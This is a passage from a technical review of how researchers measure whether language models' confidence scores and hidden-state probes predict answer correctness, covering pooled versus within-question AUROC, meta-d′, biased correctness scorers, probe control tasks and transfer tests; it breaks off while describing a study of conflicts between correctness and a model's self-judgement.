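### Two kinds of pairs inside one AUROC

AUROC has a different problem when a test contains many questions. It compares the signal's scores within pairs of one right and one wrong answer, counting a tie as half. A pair can combine answers to different questions, but only pairs from the same question hold difficulty constant.

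Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. There are ten right and ten wrong answers in total, which makes 100 pairs:

- 18 pairs come from the same question, nine from each. All are ties, so they contribute 9 points.
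- 81 pairs combine a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. The order is correct in all of them, so they contribute 81 points.
- One pair combines the right answer to the hard question with the wrong answer to the easy one. The order is wrong, so it contributes nothing.

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or .9. The within-question AUROC is .5 for both questions, so the score is useless for picking out the right answer to either. In general, if $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the shares of correctly ordered pairs of each kind, and $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{diff}}$ are the numbers of pairs, then

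$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}}$$

In a realistic test, different-question pairs far outnumber same-question pairs. With 30 questions and the same number of answers to each, two random answers share a question about one time in 30. A right and a wrong answer share one even less often, because a model gets some questions nearly always right and others nearly always wrong.

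Zhou and colleagues measured both parts. They tested five models (two from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 4, and GPT-OSS-20B) on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses. The four certainty scores all use the probabilities of the 20 likeliest next tokens, or just the likeliest one, averaged over the response. The logit gap, for example, is the difference in log probability between the likeliest token and the twentieth. Averaged over models and tests, the results were:

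| Certainty score | Same question | Different questions | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | .583 | .801 | .799 |
| Self-certainty | .584 | .799 | .797 |
| Negative entropy | .509 | .709 | .707 |
| Maximum log probability | .507 | .699 | .697 |

About 99% of the pairs compared answers to different questions, so the pooled figure is almost identical to the different-question figure. Maximum log probability did barely better than chance between answers to the same question, although the last column alone would make it look like a fair guide to correctness. The average also hides differences between models. For the larger Gemma model, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of .763 and a same-question AUROC of .498.

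The same-question results differ somewhat depending on how they are averaged. The table weights every pair equally, so questions with a balanced mix of right and wrong answers carry the most weight. If every question is weighted equally, the logit gap's figure rises from .583 to .615, and the larger Gemma model's rises from .498 to .568. Comparisons between papers need to use the same averaging method.

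Certainty was a better guide to questions than to answers partly because the test included very easy and very hard questions. Zhou and colleagues measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher average certainty was also the one the model answered correctly more often. For the logit gap, the figure was .740. It fell to .666 when they removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and the remaining lead over .615 was small enough to be chance. The advantage remained clear for negative entropy and maximum log probability.

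The timing gives better evidence that there are two signals. In the first 1,000 tokens of a response, the logit gap already ranked questions well (.723) but separated right from wrong answers to the same question no better than chance (.500). In the last 1,000 tokens, the same-question figure was .626. A score taken before the model has committed to an answer can reflect the problem, but it apparently contains little information about whether that attempt will be right.

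Most studies collect only one answer per question, so they have no same-question pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC, however high. The remaining option is to test whether a score improves a prediction based on the question alone, which is why researchers test probes against difficulty baselines.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows how large the effect can be for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A predictor given each task's difficulty, but no information about the agent's attempt, had a pooled AUROC of .945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly .5. Predictors that used information from the attempt had pooled AUROCs of only .732 to .752 and within-task AUROCs of .498 to .542, so they too were probably detecting mostly task difficulty.

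Pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes in a discussion of tests whose parts differ in difficulty. Suppose method A correctly orders 70% of both different-question and same-question pairs, while method B correctly orders 80% of different-question pairs and 50% of same-question pairs. If 1% of the pairs share a question, B scores higher on the pooled pairs, .797 to .70, although it does no better than chance at ordering two answers to the same question.

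A partial remedy is to compare only questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested a method that estimates confidence from a model's record on past tasks. Its AUROC was .08 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. The lead shrank to .05 when the paper compared only pairs of questions that the same number of three other models had solved, so difficulty for other models explains some of the lead but not most of it. One question in a pair may still be harder for this particular model, and the paper attributes the remaining lead to information about such differences.

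### Which decision needs which number

The right measure depends on the purpose. A low within-question AUROC seriously weakens the claim that a signal is about the particular answer and not just the difficulty of the question, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know when to use a stronger model.

| Decision | Relevant number |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of several answers to a question | Within-question AUROC |
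| Choosing which questions get more attempts or a stronger model | How well average confidence ranks questions |
| Withholding the least certain answers to a stream of different questions | Pooled AUROC on a similar mix of questions |
| Weighing the expected cost of acting on an answer | Calibration |
| Accepting or rejecting answers at a fixed cutoff | The two error rates at that cutoff |

Zhou and colleagues tried two of these decisions in one system. The baseline generated 256 responses to each question and took the most common answer, which was right 78.71% of the time. Their system used the stronger signal, about questions, to decide when to stop. It stopped as soon as 32 responses had a high logit gap in their first 1,000 tokens, so it generated fewer responses to questions that looked easy. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82%, and accuracy fell only to 78.44%. The system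 then used the weaker signal, about answers, to give more weight to responses with a high logit gap in their last 500 tokens, which raised accuracy to 79.54%.

Even a perfect within-question AUROC does not guarantee a better choice of answer. In another example from the same paper, four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The ranking is perfect, but if each response's vote is weighted by its certainty, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2. A weighted vote that picks the wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the signal was absent.

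### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists commonly use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two responses. In a typical task, an observer says whether they heard a faint tone in noise. The theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence on trials with and without the tone, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the observer puts the threshold.

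For a verifier that judges answers, let *H* be the share of right answers that it accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity, written *d′*, and the threshold *c* are

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

Suppose a lenient verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of −.77. A neutral verifier, also invented, accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.05 and a *c* of 0. The two are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and each would have an AUROC of about .77 if it reported its evidence as a graded score.

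Their flip accuracy differs much more. If a verifier's judgements of a right answer and of its corrupted copy are independent, the lenient verifier accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one in .9 × .4 = 36% of pairs, and the neutral one does so in .7 × .7 = 49%. A researcher who measured only verdict flips would think the neutral verifier was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the two differ mostly in their thresholds.

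Counting a repeated verdict as half correct, as the test of Euston did, narrows the gap to 65% against 70%. The lenient verifier gives different verdicts in 42% of pairs, about as often as Euston did, but so does a verifier equally biased towards "no". The near-identical wording of the paired statements could also cause repeated verdicts. These explanations can't be distinguished from the flip result alone, though reporting *H* and *F* separately would at least reveal a bias towards "yes".

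### Adjusting confidence for accuracy on the task

Confidence ratings involve two tasks. The first is the original task, such as deciding which of two patches is brighter, and the second is telling one's own right decisions from the wrong ones. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) explains that psychologists distinguish sensitivity on the second task from metacognitive bias, the tendency to give high or low ratings in general. The AUROC of confidence measures this sensitivity. In theory, bias does not affect the AUROC, because adding ten points to every rating leaves their order unchanged.

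Accuracy on the original task does affect AUROC. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that when people have to guess, even an ideal observer cannot predict which guesses will turn out right. A harder task involves more guessing and so lowers the AUROC. The effect is large. For an ideal observer whose confidence is the distance of the evidence from the threshold, raising *d′* from 1 to 2 on a two-choice task raises accuracy from 69% to 84% and AUROC from .66 to .80, even though the observer's self-knowledge has not changed.

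Meta-*d′* corrects for this. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a person actually gave. Dividing it by the person's real *d′* gives the M-ratio:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If someone has a *d′* of 2 but the AUROC of their confidence is only .66, their meta-*d′* is about 1 and their M-ratio is .5. This is usually taken to mean that their confidence ratings reflect half the sensitivity of their decisions. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate correct from incorrect decisions as well as the *d′* allows. The median M-ratio in Guggenmos's data was about .8.

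### How good the human measures are

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six data sets, all from two-choice perceptual tasks. To test validity, Rahnev altered 2% to 6% of the trials, lowering confidence by one point after correct answers and raising it by one point after wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. This test is weak, because a measure that also responded to several irrelevant things would pass it. Most of the measures were about equally precise, meaning that their drops were similar in size relative to their ordinary fluctuations.

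In the tests for irrelevant influences, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition, while the M-ratio fell by only .18. Subtracting *d′* from meta-*d′* instead of dividing by it worked less well, with a fall of .58. Average confidence also affected the measures, including AUROC, which was about half a standard deviation higher when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to be higher overall than when they were recoded to be lower. This only appears to conflict with the theory, because recoding a scale with few points changes which ratings are tied.

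The M-ratio's weakness is its low reliability. In one data set Rahnev used, 70 people did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's reliability between days was .16 with 50 trials and .42 with 400, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This limits how strong a correlation studies can find between people's M-ratios and some other trait. AUROC and the other unadjusted measures were more reliable, but perhaps only because people's accuracy on the task was itself stable.

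Guggenmos had earlier reported poor reliability in a much larger collection of experiments, with correlations of .6 or less for studies with under 400 trials. He called this test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that he had split each person's data in two instead of testing people again. Rahnev's split-half correlations were above .83 with only 100 trials, and he suggests that Guggenmos's lower figures came from experiments that mixed several conditions. Both agree that a task should not be too hard, since dividing by a *d′* near zero makes the M-ratio unstable. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, reliability was about .4 when accuracy was 60% and about .8 when it was 80%.

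### What carries over to language models

The dependence on accuracy also applies to language models. If one model is right 60% of the time and another 85%, a difference in the AUROC of their confidence may just reflect how much each had to guess. Concerns about reliability apply less directly, because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so there are rarely too few trials, and it doesn't vary from day to day as a person does. The closest counterpart to a retest is probably rewording the prompt.

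Of the warnings from psychology, the one about mixed difficulty applies best to language models. Katyal and Fleming note that when an experiment varies the difficulty of its trials, people can use difficulty as a cue to confidence, which inflates the M-ratio. The same effect raises pooled AUROC for language models. Rahnev advises psychologists to use a single difficulty level where possible, and the strictest way to follow that advice is to compare answers to the same question. Adjusting a pooled score for overall accuracy can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't correct for differences between questions.

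The M-ratio is harder to transfer to AI systems. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-*d′* for them whenever possible, which in practice means tasks with two options, such as judging whether a statement is true. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper calculated M-ratios for open-ended trivia, where the model makes no two-way choice. He used correctness in place of that choice, so *d′* and meta-*d′* both came from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio was bound to be near 1. The survey by Liu and colleagues still repeats that version's finding that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders.

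Cacioli now uses the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, a measure that doesn't require a two-way choice. Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from .151 for Gemma-2 to .300 for the base version of Llama-3 on 5,000 trivia questions. In this sample, the extra adjustment didn't change the order in which AUROC ranked the models.

It did predict how much each model gained from keeping only the half of its answers with the highest token probability. The accuracy of Llama-3's base version rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma-2's rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma-2's higher final accuracy is more useful for choosing a model, but the size of the gain, which was larger for Llama-3, matters more for studying self-knowledge.

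### When the correctness labels are biased

All the measures so far assume that the researcher knows which answers are right. For open-ended questions, an automatic scorer usually decides this by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, and the scorer makes mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows how those mistakes affect AUROC.

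If the mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, they pull AUROC towards .5. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = .5 + (\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-.5)(a+b-1)$$

With *a* and *b* both at .9, a true AUROC of .80 appears as .74, but with enough data the ranking of confidence measures stays the same.

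Scoring mistakes that share a cause with the confidence score are more harmful, because they can favour one measure over another. If every answer is right but the scorer marks the long ones as wrong, a measure that gives long answers lower confidence will have an AUROC of 1 without detecting any errors. Something similar can happen in practice, because the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities and so falls with each extra token, while common scorers based on word overlap penalise an answer that puts the right name inside a longer sentence.

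Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven scorers, on four models and four question sets. The ranking of the measures changed with the scorer. They also included answer length as a confidence measure. It did about as well as serious methods under the scorers based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 answers, each checked by four people, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human verdicts.

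The paper therefore recommends using language models as judges after checking them against human labels. It also warns that a model that helps produce the confidence score should not also judge correctness, since the score and the judgments could share errors. Similarly, a probe trained on a scorer's labels can learn the scorer's bias toward short answers, and a test that uses the same scorer will then count that bias as success.

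Biased labels changed a published result in Cacioli's trivia study. His original scorer accepted only close matches with the reference answer. Of the answers that people judged correct, it marked 53% wrong for one model and 26% for another. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. After he changed the scorer to accept a reference answer anywhere in the reply, Mistral's measured accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence went from most informative of the four models to third. The inverse relation weakened on one question set and disappeared on the other.

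With the better labels, AUROC rose slightly for three of the models, as one would expect if the old labelling errors were mostly random. For Mistral it fell from .855 to .792, which random errors cannot explain. The confidence measure was the average log probability per token, which does not automatically fall with length, but averaging over tokens evidently did not protect the old figure from labelling errors. The large sample did not protect it either, because the intervals around the old figures covered only sampling error. The new labels also contain errors, since a further check found that 18.4% of the answers the revised scorer still rejected were correct.

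Stated confidence can also fall as reasoning gets longer. In one model, *Verbal Confidence Saturation* found a correlation of −.41 between the two, or −.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. If longer reasoning leads to longer replies, a scorer that penalises long replies could make stated confidence, too, look better at predicting errors than it is.

Comparing answers to the same question does not remove scoring errors related to length, because those answers can also differ in length. These errors are less of a concern in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where the scorer only had to check a final number or letter. They affect calibration more directly. When the scorer underestimates accuracy by 13 points, as it did for Mistral, a well-calibrated model looks 13 points overconfident. Scoring errors have little effect on verdict flips if the researcher writes the wrong version and knows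 where the error is, but they can affect answer flips. If a model repeats its answer more briefly on the second attempt, the label could change from "wrong" to "right", and the study would count a correction that never happened.

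## Predicting correctness from hidden states, with controls

Most correctness probes are logistic regressions. From hidden states $h$ and their right-or-wrong labels, a program finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for which the probability

$$p(\text{right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

best matches the labels. A simpler probe takes the average state for right answers, subtracts the average state for wrong ones, and uses the difference as $w$.

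The researcher must also choose where to read the state, what to count as correct, which layer to use and how to separate training data from test data. Any of these choices can raise the AUROC without making the probe better at detecting errors. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of .881 for a probe trained to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first program would pass the unit tests, using 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

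The probe read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. That state depends only on the problem, so the probe would give the same score to every program the model could write for it. The probe can forecast success, but telling a good attempt from a bad one requires a state from during or after the answer. A later state is a problem for forecasting because the model may already have stated its conclusion. Kirin originally used all the text before the line marked "final answer", and later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion in that text.

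Correctness labels can also reflect a limit on answer length. Di Cicco stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so some of the failures may be unfinished programs. When Kirin limited a model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems to 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as right. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scorer could read were right. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token limit would have learned partly to predict which answers would be long.

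Each hidden state in Di Cicco's study contains 2,560 numbers, and each training set had about 355 problems. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on new problems is informative. Choosing the layer by its test result would bias that measure. Di Cicco split the problems 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each time, he chose the layer by a further split within the training part and used the test part only once.

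When a dataset has several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must go on the same side of the train-test split. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in nine of ten attempts, and eight of the ten are in the training set. The probe can then predict the other two just by recognising the question. Kirin reports that a similar leak inflated results in an earlier paper. Di Cicco avoided this leak by using one program per problem, but this ruled out comparing right and wrong programs for the same problem.

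### Control tasks

Researchers questioned what probes learn long before they used them to predict correctness. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

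A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's nearly identical accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence that ELMo's states represent grammar, because it could have memorised the tags for most of the words. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

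Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change which one looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, which doesn't quite show that it needs the hidden state to solve the real task.

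Correctness has no vocabulary to randomise, so later work uses other shuffled controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the effect of position and breaks the link to everything else. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of .284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and .263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling correctness labels among answers to the same question would control for question difficulty in the same way.

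In Kirin, probes trained on shuffled labels to pick the best of several finished answers were right 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. Kirin found no explanation for this, so it compared each probe with its own shuffled-label control instead of with 28%. One probe was right 40% of the time, which looked well above chance, but it beat its control by only six points.

A probe can be highly selective without detecting correctness. One that used only the difficulty of the question would predict the real labels well and fully shuffled labels badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation really encodes the target property, which is too strong for correctness. Control tasks test whether the probe could learn the labels by itself, but they don't distinguish correctness from something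 correlated with it.

### Baselines without hidden states

To test for such a rival, a researcher can try to predict the same labels from things anyone could measure without opening the model. Di Cicco used the length of the prompt, which gave an AUROC of .657 by itself. Three more flexible models of prompt length did no better. Di Cicco also removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. If $h_j$ is one of the 2,560 numbers and $L$ is the prompt's length in tokens, the probe receives

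$$\tilde h_j = h_j-(\alpha_j+\beta_j L)$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ come from a regression on the training problems. The AUROC fell only from .881 to .842, so length explains little of the probe's success. But length is a poor stand-in for difficulty. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco did not put these grades into the baseline. A state that encoded only the grade would probably have survived the removal of length almost intact.

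Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much stronger baseline. Their probe also read the hidden state at the end of the question. For the baseline, they used a separate OpenAI model to turn the text of each question into 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on those to predict whether the language model would answer correctly. On trivia questions like those in training, this classifier scored higher than the hidden-state probe for five of the six language models, for example .852 to .804 for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored higher only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, by .826 to .759. For most of the models, then, the probe's success could be explained by information that a good reader could find in the question.

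Kirin shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times on every token, with a probe that read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles. In the decisive test, on 1,164 new puzzles, adding the hidden states to a baseline of token probabilities raised the AUROC by .153. When Kirin also added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the number of steps in its proof, the gain shrank to .053, with an interval from −.006 to .109. The test set contained only 59 wrong answers, too few to establish whether the remaining gain is real.

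Earlier versions of Kirin's paper also compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few baseline features, which left the baseline features with about 0.01% of the weight. The "combined" probe was in effect a hidden-state probe, so its lead over the baseline did not measure what the hidden states added to the baseline.

Kirin's probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of same-question pairs. Difficulty can't explain this result, but how soon the model answered, or the text itself, might. In most of the pairs, the model reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one. The probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the rest, so it may have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too soon. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. The effect was not clearly present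 on grade-school mathematics (53%) or in a sister model (57%).

### Probes on new data

A probe can also learn cues that work only in its training set, and testing it on different data can reveal this. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other nine. The probes usually did no better on those than the best score computed from the model's output probabilities, so the many AUROCs above .5 do not by themselves show a general signal of error. The probes beat that score mostly where the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

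Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on trivia predicted whether models would correctly answer other factual questions, such as which country a city is in or when a famous person was born, but did poorly on grade-school mathematics. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC on cities was .880, against .672 for the baseline built from the question's text. On the mathematics problems, the six models' AUROCs ranged from .499 to .601.

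They conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because the probe was a simple difference of averages while the baseline was a logistic regression or a set of decision trees. A more flexible classifier is more likely to learn quirks of its training data, so some of the probe's advantage may come from its simplicity. Familiarity is another possible explanation. One model's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to have the lowest scores.

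Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested transfer on code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers trained probes on the state just before that verdict, and compared them with the probability of "Yes", which needs no training. They then moved the probes between Python, C++ and Java, using different problems for training and testing. The AUROCs for whether a program passed its tests were:

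| Model | Score | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probe | .878 | .790 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of "Yes" | .759 | .755 |
| gpt-oss | Probe | .859 | .693 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of "Yes" | .696 | .691 |

For gpt-oss, the probe's whole advantage disappeared in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder it shrank to .035, which was no longer statistically significant.

The results also depended on what the probe predicted. Campos and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right, rather than whether the program was correct. These differ because a model that rejects a faulty program has given a right verdict on a wrong program. When transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more practical tasks, the verdict probes fell to .480 for Qwen3-Coder and .478 for gpt-oss, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen3-Coder's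 program probe fell to .656, not far below the .688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself.

Program correctness probably transferred better because the probes had learned to recognise problems that the model tends to fail. Campos and colleagues checked this with a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. Its AUROC was .891, about the same as the .895 of a probe that read the state at the end of the finished program. For gpt-oss, the corresponding AUROCs were .720 and .864. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem, the gpt-oss probe at the end of the code still had an AUROC of .781, so the model's states contained information about the particular program. In a new language, that AUROC fell to .623.

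Holding the problem fixed during training is one way to keep a probe from relying on problem difficulty. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) pair a correct and an incorrect program for the same task and subtract one program's hidden state from the other's, which cancels any part of the state that depends only on the task. They then find the direction in which these differences vary most and score new programs along it.

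Choosing among a model's sampled programs with this score solved 51.1% more BigCodeBench tasks than taking its single direct answer. But choosing among them at random solved 32.5% more, so the score accounts for only part of the gain. In their multiple-choice test, the right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising how reference solutions are written. The method also did not solve the problem of transfer. In Campos and colleagues' comparison, it fell to .580 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder, below the ordinary probe.

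### Errors that a model repeats

A model that is unsure often gives different answers when asked the same question again, and a detector can do well by picking up signs of this inconsistency. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that vary in this way from errors the model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They then built two test sets of equal size, each with the same number of right answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones.

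They tried four types of detector: token probability, P(True), a probe, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several samples. Averaged over four models and two question sets, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | .75 | .56 |
| P(True) | .79 | .66 |
| Semantic entropy | .88 | .46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | .89 | .75 |
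| Probe, trained on the same question set | .91 | .81 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost by definition, because the method treats agreement as a sign of correctness and the researchers had selected errors on which the model agrees with itself. The probe's drop in performance is more informative. A lack of examples can't explain it, since the probe had trained on self-consistent errors in that condition. Some of its success on inconsistent errors probably came from detecting that the model was uncertain rather than wrong. Its AUROC of .81 shows that it also detected something else, but question difficulty could again have contributed, because the right and wrong answers belonged to different questions.

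This weakness may matter more as models improve. On science questions, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors were much rarer in the largest models of two families than in the smallest, while the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. A detector tested on a small model would therefore face a larger share of these harder-to-detect errors in a large one. Adding a probe on a second model's states raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from .81 to .86. The two models often made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error.

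### Scores that respond to other faults

Some detectors use no labelled examples and instead measure the geometry of the hidden states. The "hidden score" measures the volume spanned by a response's hidden states, adjusted for the number of tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. Researchers have proposed measures like these for finding hallucinations, a word that covers several kinds of bad output.

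Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, separated the kinds. They wrote short responses to questions about multiplication, the dates of events and word counts, introduced one fault at a time, and fed the responses to Llama 3.1 8B. With the three subjects pooled, the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault were:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
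|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | .57 | .56 | .60 |
| Hedged wording ("probably") | .69 | .59 | .66 |
| Answer to a different question | .94 | .81 | .96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | .03 | 1.00 | .08 |
| Response cut short | .83 | .39 | .83 |

These are the best results from any layer, so they somewhat overstate performance. Even so, all three scores were worst, or nearly worst, at detecting wrong answers, the fault that matters most here, while at least one of them was very good at detecting irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete text. The .03 means that the incoherent response almost always got a better hidden score than a correct one. A high AUROC on a mixed set of hallucinations could therefore come mostly from detecting faults other than wrong answers.

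The scores did contain some information about correctness. On multiplication alone, the hidden score reached an AUROC of .92 for the largest errors, but its typical values differed so much between subjects that pooling hid the effect. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with six copies in which they changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score and divided by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. For the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's pooled AUROC from .56 to .96. Like a comparison within one question, the correction works because the copies share everything with the original except the number. It requires knowing where the answer is and which wrong answers to try, which was easy with responses written from a template.

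### What the information is about and whether the model uses it

If a probe passes these tests, a simple classifier can predict correctness from a hidden state, which is evidence that the state contains this information in an accessible form. It doesn't follow that the model has computed whether its answer is right. The model computes the state from the text, and Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a state that preserves the input. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, but a simple probe can just as easily detect a simple property that correlates with correctness.

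As with Campbell and Fiske's matrix, researchers can rule out only the rival explanations they think of. None of the controls above separates correctness from the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct, which usually matches the correctness label.

Good prediction is also weak evidence that the model uses the information. Campos and colleagues searched each model's states for a small part that controlled its verdict, so that copying the part from one program's state to another's would transfer the verdict too. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying it produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. Yet in a new programming language, a probe on that part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only .52 to .58. The part that controlled the verdict therefore contained almost no usable information about whether the verdict was right.

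## Cases where correctness and the model's own judgement conflict

Suppose a model gives 500 right and 500 wrong answers, endorses 90% of the right ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. A probe that detected only endorsement would have an AUROC of .9 for correctness. Correctness and self-judgement agree on 900 of the answers, so only the other 100 can show which of the two the probe detects. On those 100, a score that follows correctness has an AUROC of 1, and a score that follows self-judgement has an AUROC of 0.

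Lu collected conflicts of this kind from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered each question eight times. The questions came from two pools, 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 records about which actor played a character in a film. Where a model had given at least one right and one wrong answer, the study picked one of each at random and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the study only if both replies were confident, with a probability of "Yes" of at least .7 or at most .3. This gives four kinds of answer:

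| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

The answer 197 to 14 × 14 belongs in C. The hidden states come from the last token of each answer, before the model reads the question about its belief.

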